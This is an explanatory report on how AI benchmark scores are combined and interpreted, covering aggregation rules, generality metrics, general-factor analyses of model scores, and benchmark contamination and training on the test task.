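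Removing solved tasks has the opposite effect. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes how testers of people, animals and machines drop very easy items, which everyone solves, and very hard ones, which nobody solves. These items can't help tell test-takers apart, but dropping them changes the average. If a system scores 0.98 on six of 20 tasks and averages 0.70 overall, dropping those six lowers its average to 0.58. A rival that also scores 0.98 on the six and averages 0.65 overall falls to 0.51, so the gap grows from five points to seven. Dropping tasks that nobody can do raises both averages.

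Filtering items by results can also disadvantage the models used to filter them. In an extreme case, suppose two equally good models each independently solve half of a large set of items, and the builder removes every item the first model solved. The first model then scores 0, while the second still scores 50%. Real filters are less extreme, but a new model can still gain some advantage over the models whose results were used to choose the items.

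### Five ways to combine the scores

Even if the tasks are drawn perfectly at random, evaluators still have to combine many scores into one. Suppose one system, Steady, scores 0.7 on each of ten tasks, while another, Patchy, scores 1.0 on seven of them and 0 on the other three.

| Way of combining | Steady | Patchy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0 |
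| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Full profile | 0.7 on all ten | 1.0 on seven, 0 on three |

The arithmetic mean estimates how often a system succeeds on a task drawn at random from the target, so it is the natural choice for a claim about average performance. It gives Steady and Patchy the same score, although they would be useful to different people. Someone who can check answers and try again would do better with Steady. If its attempts are independent, allowing three attempts raises its success rate to 97%, whereas Patchy will keep failing the same three tasks. Someone who knows which three tasks Patchy fails and can give them to a colleague would prefer Patchy.

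The mean also gives more influence to tasks on which the systems' scores differ widely. If scores run from 0.40 to 0.80 on one task and from 0.70 to 0.74 on another, the first will largely determine the ranking, even with equal weights. Zhang and Hardt add that a point gained on an easy task counts as much as one gained on a task where progress is harder.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It suits a job with ten steps that must all succeed, because if the steps are independent, the product is the probability of completing the job. But it depends too heavily on scores near zero. If each task has 100 items and Patchy gets one lucky answer on each of its three bad tasks, its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.25.

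The minimum score suits a buyer who needs a certain standard on every task. However, adding tasks can lower the minimum but never raise it, and chance variation in the scores also tends to lower it. If a system's true score is 0.70 on each of 20 tasks and each task has 50 items, its lowest measured score will be about 0.58 on average.

Mean rank ignores the size of each lead, so it avoids comparing points on different tasks. Patchy comes first here because it wins on seven tasks, and it would still come first if it scored only 0.71 on them. The HELM benchmark uses win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, which gives the same order as mean rank when there are no ties. The main drawback of mean rank is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models, here named P, Q and R, on nine tasks.

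| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after model S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q have ten wins each and R has seven. S loses to Q on all nine tasks and to P on six, so Q now has 19 wins and P has 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, which doesn't affect the order.) Adding S has moved Q ahead of P, although the order of P, Q and R on each task is unchanged.

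A cleverer rule would not remove the difficulty entirely. Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- A model that is ahead of another on every task is ahead of it overall.
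- No single task always decides the overall order.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the list.

Win rate violates the last condition. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes voting rules as alternatives to the mean and studies when a system is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each rival on a majority of tasks. The example with P, Q and R has no such winner, because P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

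The rule for combining scores also affects what a developer can gain by training on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such training as manipulation of a vote. If a rule uses only rankings, and a higher place on one dataset never hurts a model overall, a developer does best by getting its model ranked as high as possible on every dataset it trains on. Once the model ranks first on a dataset, further points there don't help, whereas under the arithmetic mean every extra point raises the model's overall score.

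A full profile lists the scores on each task without combining them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks like this, in which each user supplies weights and each set of weights produces its own ranking of the models. We can tell from a profile alone which of two systems is better only if one of them is at least as good on every task. Otherwise the reader has to apply her own weights, as in the consultancy example.

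### Generality as a matter of difficulty

The difference between Steady and Patchy suggests measuring generality by how evenly a system performs. Low variance in scores across tasks is a poor measure of this, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, even though each of its scores is exactly twice as large. If each result is either pass or fail, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the mean, so it adds no information to the mean.

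Hernández-Orallo and colleagues base their later metric on difficulty instead. A system is fully general, on their definition, if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. They plot the system's average success ψ(h) at each difficulty h and calculate

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve;
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh;
- generality: Γ = 1/S.

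M grows when successes fall on harder tasks. For a given capability, M is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks, and the spread is then zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1, where a system that does equally well at every difficulty scores 0.

In the next table, the ten tasks lie evenly along a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

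| System | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy, if it fails the three hardest tasks | 7 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Steady | 7 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Patchy, if it fails the three easiest tasks | 7 | 6.5 | 0.15 | −1 |
| Solves only the easiest task | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Scores 0.1 on every task | 1 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Patchy has either the highest or the lowest possible generality, depending on which tasks it fails, even though its mean and variance are the same in both cases. This distinction is useful to someone who has to rely on the system. She can predict its failures from a task's difficulty if it fails only the hardest tasks, but if it solves hard problems and fails trivial ones, she can't trust it with anything she hasn't tested.

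The last two rows show that a poor system can count as general. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing else has infinite generality, because its successes end as sharply as those of a system that stops at difficulty 7. Hernández-Orallo accepted this in 2019, writing that an agent that is perfect at every task and one that is calamitous at every task would both be completely general. He and his colleagues deliberately separate generality from capability, so that a simple assistant that can do many easy things counts as general but not very capable. A generality score therefore has to be reported with a capability score. The unnormalised version also ranks a system that scores 0.1 everywhere as more general than Steady, but normalising removes this quirk.

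Dhar and colleagues cite this metric but print a different formula for the spread. Under their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 7 has a spread of 5.3, while one that solves everything only up to difficulty 1 has a spread of 0.3. The more capable system would count as much less general, which the original definition was designed to avoid.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, other primates, rats and AI systems, on tests that ranged from mazes to video games. Average normalised generality was positive in all 13 of their analyses, from 0.28 for rats remembering smells to 0.91 for primates on a set of cognitive tests. Its correlation with capability was between −0.2 and 0.2 in nine of the 13, so more capable individuals were usually neither more nor less general. The contrast between capability and generality was clearest on the letter-series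 test, where test-takers continue or complete a sequence of letters. Two simple programs built around regular progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 human participants. They solved hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones that followed another pattern. All the AI systems in the study date from 2021 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current language models.

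The metric needs a difficulty scale, and the results can change with the scale. For 419 programs that identify species of iris, the correlation between generality and capability was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another, and the most general type of program also changed. The test also has to run from trivial tasks to nearly impossible ones, a range that benchmark builders usually trim. The metric covers only the tasks in the test, so a chess program that solves every chess problem up to a certain difficulty would have maximum generality on a test of chess problems.

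### How much rankings depend on tasks and weights

The choice of tasks affects rankings. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several popular benchmarks that choosing different tasks could significantly change how methods compared. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), reviewing later work, reports that even modest changes to the set of tasks can change which model ranks first when many are compared.

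Zhang and Hardt measured how far model rankings could move in seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks. They considered replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between the models' scores on that task but keeps their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then used a computer search to find how much noise to add to each task to disturb the overall ranking most.

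On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, the search reversed 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models and moved one model by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks resemble one another, it reversed 12% of pairs. Across the benchmarks, the more the order of the models differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking could change. Zhang and Hardt also split ImageNet, a single image-recognition test, into 20 random parts and treated each part as a task. The ranking barely moved because the parts were all versions of one task, so a stable ranking is not evidence that a benchmark is broad.

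These are worst cases, since the search could remove 99% or more of a task's influence. When it had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, it reversed 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM. Zhang and Hardt regard the changes as irrelevant to which model is better, so they treat the instability as a flaw in the benchmark. But if the tasks really do rank models differently, the combined ranking has to depend somewhat on the weights. A reader who has already chosen weights for her own target doesn't face this uncertainty.

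*BenchScope* (2026) tests a more typical case, ranking many models on six tasks with random weights instead of the worst ones. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of trials.

Removing a task had a similar effect. The six include MMLU-Pro and BBH, on which the models' scores have a correlation of 0.96, so a plain average counts nearly the same information twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten and about 97% of all pairs kept their order. Including both tasks therefore changed which model came first but had little effect on the overall order. *BenchScope* also compares every choice of four tasks out of the six. The best choice kept about 97% of pairs in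 their original order and the worst about 88%. *BenchScope* concludes that the choice of tasks affects the ranking more than their weights do.

Hardy and colleagues tested whether a better way of combining scores would predict results on tasks outside the pool. They compared the plain mean over their nine tasks with an adjusted score, which estimates each model's ability after allowing for the scaffolds, tasks and items it happened to get, and checked both against four agent benchmarks they had left out. Agreement with the rankings on those benchmarks averaged 0.46 for the plain mean and 0.79 for the adjusted score, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The adjusted score did better on all four, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap on every benchmark.

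## Testing whether one common ability explains the scores

If one ability explains systems' results on many tasks, systems that do well on one task should usually do well on the others. Researchers test this by correlating the columns of a table that has a row for each system and a column for each task. They need many systems because each correlation is calculated across systems, so one system's scores aren't enough, however many tasks it takes.

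### From a table of scores to a general factor

In this invented example, four systems have taken three tasks.

| System | Coding | Law | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The correlation is 0.85 between coding and law, 0.89 between coding and physics, and 0.57 between law and physics, on a scale from −1 to 1. Psychologists call this a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different tasks correlate positively across a population of test-takers.

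The researcher next measures how much of the variation one number per system could capture. She rescales each of the three columns to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. She then finds the weighted sum of the columns that has the largest variance, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and here its variance is 2.55, or 85% of the total. A single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across tasks is called a general factor.

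A related method, factor analysis, allows each task some variation of its own and models only the correlations between tasks. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher proposes a structure in advance and tests how well it fits. Published studies use both methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

The percentages also depend on the number of tasks. If every pair of n tasks has the same correlation r, then

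share of the first factor = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With r = 0.5, the share is 75% for two tasks, 60% for five and 52.5% for 20. The share therefore tends to be larger in a study with few tasks than in one with many, even if the tasks are no more closely related.

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single "general intelligence", g, to explain it. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the first factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. He distinguishes psychometric g, this statistical regularity, from psychological g, a capacity that causes it. Psychologists who accept the regularity disagree about whether such a capacity exists.

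### What researchers have found in AI systems

AI systems' scores on different tasks don't always have strong positive correlations. Hernández-Orallo analysed 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition on 245 tasks (five levels in each of 49 games). The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and about four in ten pairs of tasks had no positive correlation. He concluded that the best programs weren't really general-purpose players, although the organisers had designed the competition to encourage generality.

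Hernández-Orallo also tested 400 randomly generated programs on 256 tasks. Each task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and change by a fixed rule. A program moved along the row, could change the cell it was on, and earned a reward for being surrounded by 1s. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125. A program that just wrote 1s would do well under many of the rules, so he reversed the goal for half of the tasks and let the programs see their rewards. The average correlation across 256 new programs fell to 0.004. Most of the original correlation had apparently come from giving every task the same goal.

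Language models' scores correlate much more strongly, but early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used confirmatory factor analysis on the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "artificial general achievement", because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the studies' choice of tests. A set of tests has to cover nearly all the relevant abilities before its factors mean much. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may need a different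 one.

Krakauer's analysis covers 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance in their scores. On four of the benchmarks, its share falls from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

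He also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction alone produces nearly the same average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five rescaled scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that have equal variances and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. After the subtraction, the competition mathematics and science scores had a correlation of 0.59, which suggests a common skill, though 19 models is a small sample for such a conclusion.

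*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covered far more models, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard for models anyone can download. (Hardy, Azam and colleagues' work on agents is a separate study.) Hardy, Reuel and colleagues used the models' answers to individual items on six benchmarks to compare six possible structures. The table shows four of them.

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-out answers |
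|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general factor plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure in the last row, which combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor improves the fit because it explains why scores on different benchmarks correlate. But the structure predicts held-out answers no more accurately than six unrelated factors do. This is possible because the held-out answers come from the same six benchmarks, so a model's other answers on a benchmark already show how good it is at that benchmark.

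Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the items into six artificial benchmarks, and the more flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that each benchmark measures a distinct skill. Even the best structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula, in which model m has capability C and benchmark b has difficulty D and slope α:

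expected score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

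This formula makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and a new one on benchmarks 3 and 4. The results of a third model tested on benchmarks 2 and 3 link the other two. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1.

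They acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result, even though the answers would be the same.

The formula still reproduces most scores fairly well. On average, the fitted values account for 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25. Some errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

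Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the index's data to look for further dimensions. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it behaves like a general factor. The second component gives positive weights to tasks that involve operating software and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

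To check whether these components could be due to chance, Epoch compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The general component was far larger than chance would produce, Claudiness was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch had to fill many gaps in the table using results from each model's five most similar models, which may have made the data look somewhat more one-dimensional than they are.

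### A general factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose systems have 100 independent skills, all equally variable. Each task draws on 50 skills chosen at random, and a system's score is the sum of its levels in those skills. Two tasks then share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5 on average.

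With 20 such tasks, the formula above shows that the first factor explains (1 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 52.5% of the variance. No other factor explains much more than 5%. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a positive manifold and one dominant factor, similar to the one in Epoch's data, even though the skills are all independent of one another.

In Thomson's model, the first factor has a correlation of about 0.98 with the sum of all 100 skills, so it is an excellent measure of a system's total skill. But it corresponds to nothing else in the system, and improving one skill leaves the other 99 unchanged.

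Larger shares are possible too. Krakauer's 90% on five benchmarks requires an average correlation of about 0.875, which would arise if each benchmark drew on 87 or 88 of the 100 skills. As the overlap grows, the distinction between one ability and many matters less. If every task used all 100 skills equally, the total of those skills would be a common ability made up of parts.

Now suppose one common ability accounts for half the variance on each task, and the other half is specific to that task. Every pair of tasks again has a correlation of 0.5, and the first factor across 20 tasks again accounts for 52.5% of the total variance. The two models predict almost the same table of correlations, so no analysis of that table can reliably tell them apart.

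Other theories of human intelligence also explain the positive manifold without a single cause. In mutualism, abilities help one another develop. For example, reading helps a child learn history, and the vocabulary she picks up from history helps her read. In process overlap theory, different tests require overlapping sets of mental processes. For language models, another possible explanation is that most of them learn from similar collections of text.

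### Differences in size and date

Benchmark tables usually mix models from several years and of very different sizes, and this mix alone can produce a general factor. Suppose a table contains equal numbers of old and new models. The old ones average 30% on every task and the new ones 70%. Within each group, scores on each task have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the other tasks. Across the whole table, however, the correlation between any two tasks is 0.8. With 20 tasks, the first factor accounts for 81% of the variance in the whole table but only 5% within either group.

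Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Across about 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between model rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch says that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate highly, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

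Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark and keeping only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so steady progress over time isn't the whole explanation. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost, and this adjustment doesn't remove those differences.

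Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose by 1.05 units with each tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Five of the six benchmark-specific factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13 units. The sixth, for MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52, which suggests that larger models gain extra factual knowledge on top of their general improvement. The general factor in this population is therefore partly a measure of model size. Many of the 4,000 models were also modified or merged versions of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

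The strength of a general factor can differ between groups of people. Spearman found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in a group with low ability and 0.47 in a group with normal ability. Psychologists still dispute the explanation, and some think the difference is a statistical artefact of how much the scores vary within each group. As Hernández-Orallo explains, a positive manifold (positive correlations between all the tests) is a property of the tests and the population together, so it makes no sense to say that a single model has a strong general factor.

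### What would separate the explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, both of which would produce benchmark scores with one dominant dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all.

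AI's history offers examples of each. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next piece of text, but they also beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

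The explanations make different predictions once researchers stop comparing large models with small ones.

| Explanation | Models of mixed size and date | Models of equal compute and date | One model after extra training on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common ability | Positive correlations | Positive correlations, unless compute alone determines the ability | Gains on all tasks, if the training raises the ability |
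| Overlapping skills | Positive correlations | Positive correlations, if the models still differ in their skills | Gains on tasks that use the trained skills |
| Unrelated abilities, all raised by larger budgets | Positive correlations | Correlations near zero | Gains on the trained task only |

Comparing models trained with equal compute helps test whether one common ability explains the scores, but it can't settle the question alone. If the correlations between benchmark scores disappeared, the common factor found across models with different amounts of compute would mainly reflect those differences, though more compute might still have raised scores by raising one common ability. If the correlations remained, the cause could be a common ability, overlap in the skills the benchmarks require, or better training data for some models. A developer that trains its models on every popular benchmark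 would also produce positive correlations.

A researcher could get more direct evidence by training a model further on a single task, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the change on tasks that have no obvious connection with it. Improvement on nearly all of them would favour a common ability, while improvement on a recognisable subset would favour overlapping skills. She would have to check that the model hadn't merely learned something about tests, such as how to format its answers.

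Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers used for training, so they don't know what is unusual for a model. Results on new kinds of task are still the closest available evidence that one common ability explains the scores.

### Predicting scores without knowing the cause

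Someone who uses an index to choose a model may not care why the scores correlate. A general factor could predict scores on untested tasks whatever produces it, just as a barometer helps to forecast rain without causing it.

In Thomson's model, the first factor of 20 tasks correlates at about 0.69 with a new task that draws on 50 of the same 100 skills. A true common ability that accounts for half of each task's variance would give the same correlation. If half of the new task's skills come from outside the 100, the first factor's correlation with it falls to about 0.35. If all of them do, it falls to zero, although a true common ability would still help with the task. Whether the scores come from one common ability or from overlapping skills therefore matters mainly for tasks unlike the tested ones.

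Published tests of prediction mostly concern similar tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the data and predicts it from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This method is useful for filling gaps in a table, but it can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken yet, because the formula needs a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, which come from other models' scores on it. Part of the 86% probably comes from knowing which benchmarks are easy and which are hard.

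The same paper also tests whether capability predicts a measure outside the benchmarks, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had tested. On the remaining 40%, the line accounted for 85% of the variance. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data for the comparison was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, accounted for 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

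METR's tasks mostly involve software, which several benchmarks in the index also test. Capabilities and time horizons have both risen steadily, so release dates alone might also predict time horizons well. To show that the index adds information beyond release dates, a researcher would have to compare the two sets of predictions, or test how well the index ranks models released within a few months of one another.

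The researchers also tested whether the benchmarks that developers favour overstate capability. They estimated capability once from benchmarks that major developers report and once from benchmarks that none of them report, all from 2024 or later. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, compared with the 0.55 units that leading models gained per year. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

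The adjusted score that Hardy, Azam and colleagues computed for agents also predicted rankings on benchmarks outside its pool fairly well, though most of these comparisons covered few models. Together, these results are good evidence that we can predict a model's score on another benchmark of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence for predictions about work unlike any benchmark.

### Whether the common ability has to be real

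Dhar and colleagues think evaluators don't need to assume a common ability. They use "realism" to mean the assumption that benchmark success reflects a real trait called intelligence, and argue that there is no agreement on what this trait is. They also compare scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often used as an intelligence test, with those on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles weren't always the ones people preferred. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs, including how its success changes with difficulty.

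Dhar and colleagues use an example to show that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a common trait. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and fails at polo. The third assumes a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example doesn't show that no common trait exists, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports are incompatible.

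Their formal definition of realism is also very weak. It states that a model M has a list of numbers I(M), and that its performance on each task t is a function g_t of this list. For any finite set of tasks, I(M) could just be the model's scores, with g_t selecting the score for task t. Realism becomes a substantial claim only if a short list, perhaps a single number, is enough, and factor studies are meant to test whether it is.

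People who argue that human intelligence is a real trait have more evidence than a single positive manifold. Krakauer cites research in which separate sets of tests, built independently to measure different abilities, produced general factors that correlated with each other above 0.95. The general factor also predicts education, job performance and health, and researchers have found something similar in mice. These findings would be unlikely if the factor were an accident of one set of tests.

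Yet Thomson's model can also produce the agreement between sets of tests. If two researchers each assemble 20 tasks, and each task draws on 50 of the same 100 skills, their first factors correlate at about 0.95. Agreement shows that both researchers are measuring the same thing, which could be one ability or the total of many skills.

The hypothesis of a common ability can still be useful, because it predicts that a model with more of the ability should do better even on tasks that share no skills with those it was trained on. Overlapping skills don't predict this. The hypothesis also gives researchers a reason to look for what inside a model produces the ability, which is easier to investigate in a computer program than in a brain. A company choosing a model for familiar work doesn't need the hypothesis, because a factor that predicts performance well is equally useful under either explanation.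 Someone who claims that a model will succeed at unfamiliar work needs either the hypothesis or results on that work to support that claim.

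## Testing the claim on new kinds of task

An evaluator who doubts that a breadth score carries over to unfamiliar work can try the system on some. She learns most if she predicts the result first and uses kinds of task that didn't exist when the developer trained the system. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the system: the version of the model, the software around it, its tools, the number of attempts, and the time and money it may spend.
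2. Write down the score that the claim of general capability predicts, and the result that would count against the claim.
3. Obtain new task families from people with no stake in the result.
4. Run the system and mark its answers by rules announced beforehand.
5. Compare the result with the prediction.

A breadth score alone doesn't predict how a model will score on new tasks, because they may be much harder than the old ones. The tester can instead write down a rule for making the prediction, and use other models' scores to measure the difficulty. Suppose GPT-4 scores 23% on the new tasks and GPT-5 scores 88%, as in the earlier example of Epoch AI's formula. The tasks then have a difficulty of about 2 and a slope of about 3, so a model with a capability of 2.3 should score about 71%. If it scores 40%, its capability estimate overstated what it could do on these tasks. In practice, the tester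 would want more than two models to estimate the difficulty. The tester should also record a prediction based only on release dates, for comparison.

The new task families must differ from the benchmark's task pool but stay within the target distribution. A maze game, even an entirely new one, may not test a claim about office work. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of small puzzle games, gives a practical rule for judging whether tasks differ enough. The foundation asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 1,000 lines of code and a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer solves both, the games are probably too similar.

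### What 30 passes allow

Suppose the evaluator draws 30 new families at random from everything the claim covers, and the system passes all of them. If it would fail on a share p of such families, the chance of 30 passes is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

A result with no failures is therefore still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10%. When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of task families.

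| New families tested | Failures | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 31% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The calculation requires the task families to be drawn independently. Thirty puzzle games from one studio would be good evidence about that studio's games, but for a claim about all cognitive work they would count as close to a single family. Few evaluators could assemble 299 separate families, so this method can't realistically show that a system almost never fails on new kinds of task.

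### Special preparation

The table of assumptions in the section on tested and untested tasks includes one about special preparation, which takes two main forms. Test items can get into a system's training data, so the system has already seen the answers. A developer can also train a system heavily on the kind of task in the test without using any test items.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, examines how training on the kind of task used in a test affects comparisons between models. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress had come from training on such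 questions, which the older models lacked.

Different checks reveal the two forms. In this invented example, all the tasks are equally difficult, and the system would score 70% without preparation.

| Preparation | Original items | Fresh items of the same kind | New task family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Leaked test items | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Training on the kind of task | 90% | 90% | 70% |

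Testing a system on new items of the same kind shows whether the benchmark's original items leaked into its training data. But a system that has trained on that kind of task does just as well on the new items. Only a different family of tasks shows whether its ability is general or limited to the kind of task it trained on.

The foundation believes that developers prepared their models, deliberately or not, for its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in these benchmarks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The scored puzzles were secret, which protects against leaks. But a developer can still have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, few of the secret puzzles would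 be unfamiliar to the model.

ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The model had clearly learned from ARC material, but many ARC puzzles are public, so this doesn't show that Google targeted the test.

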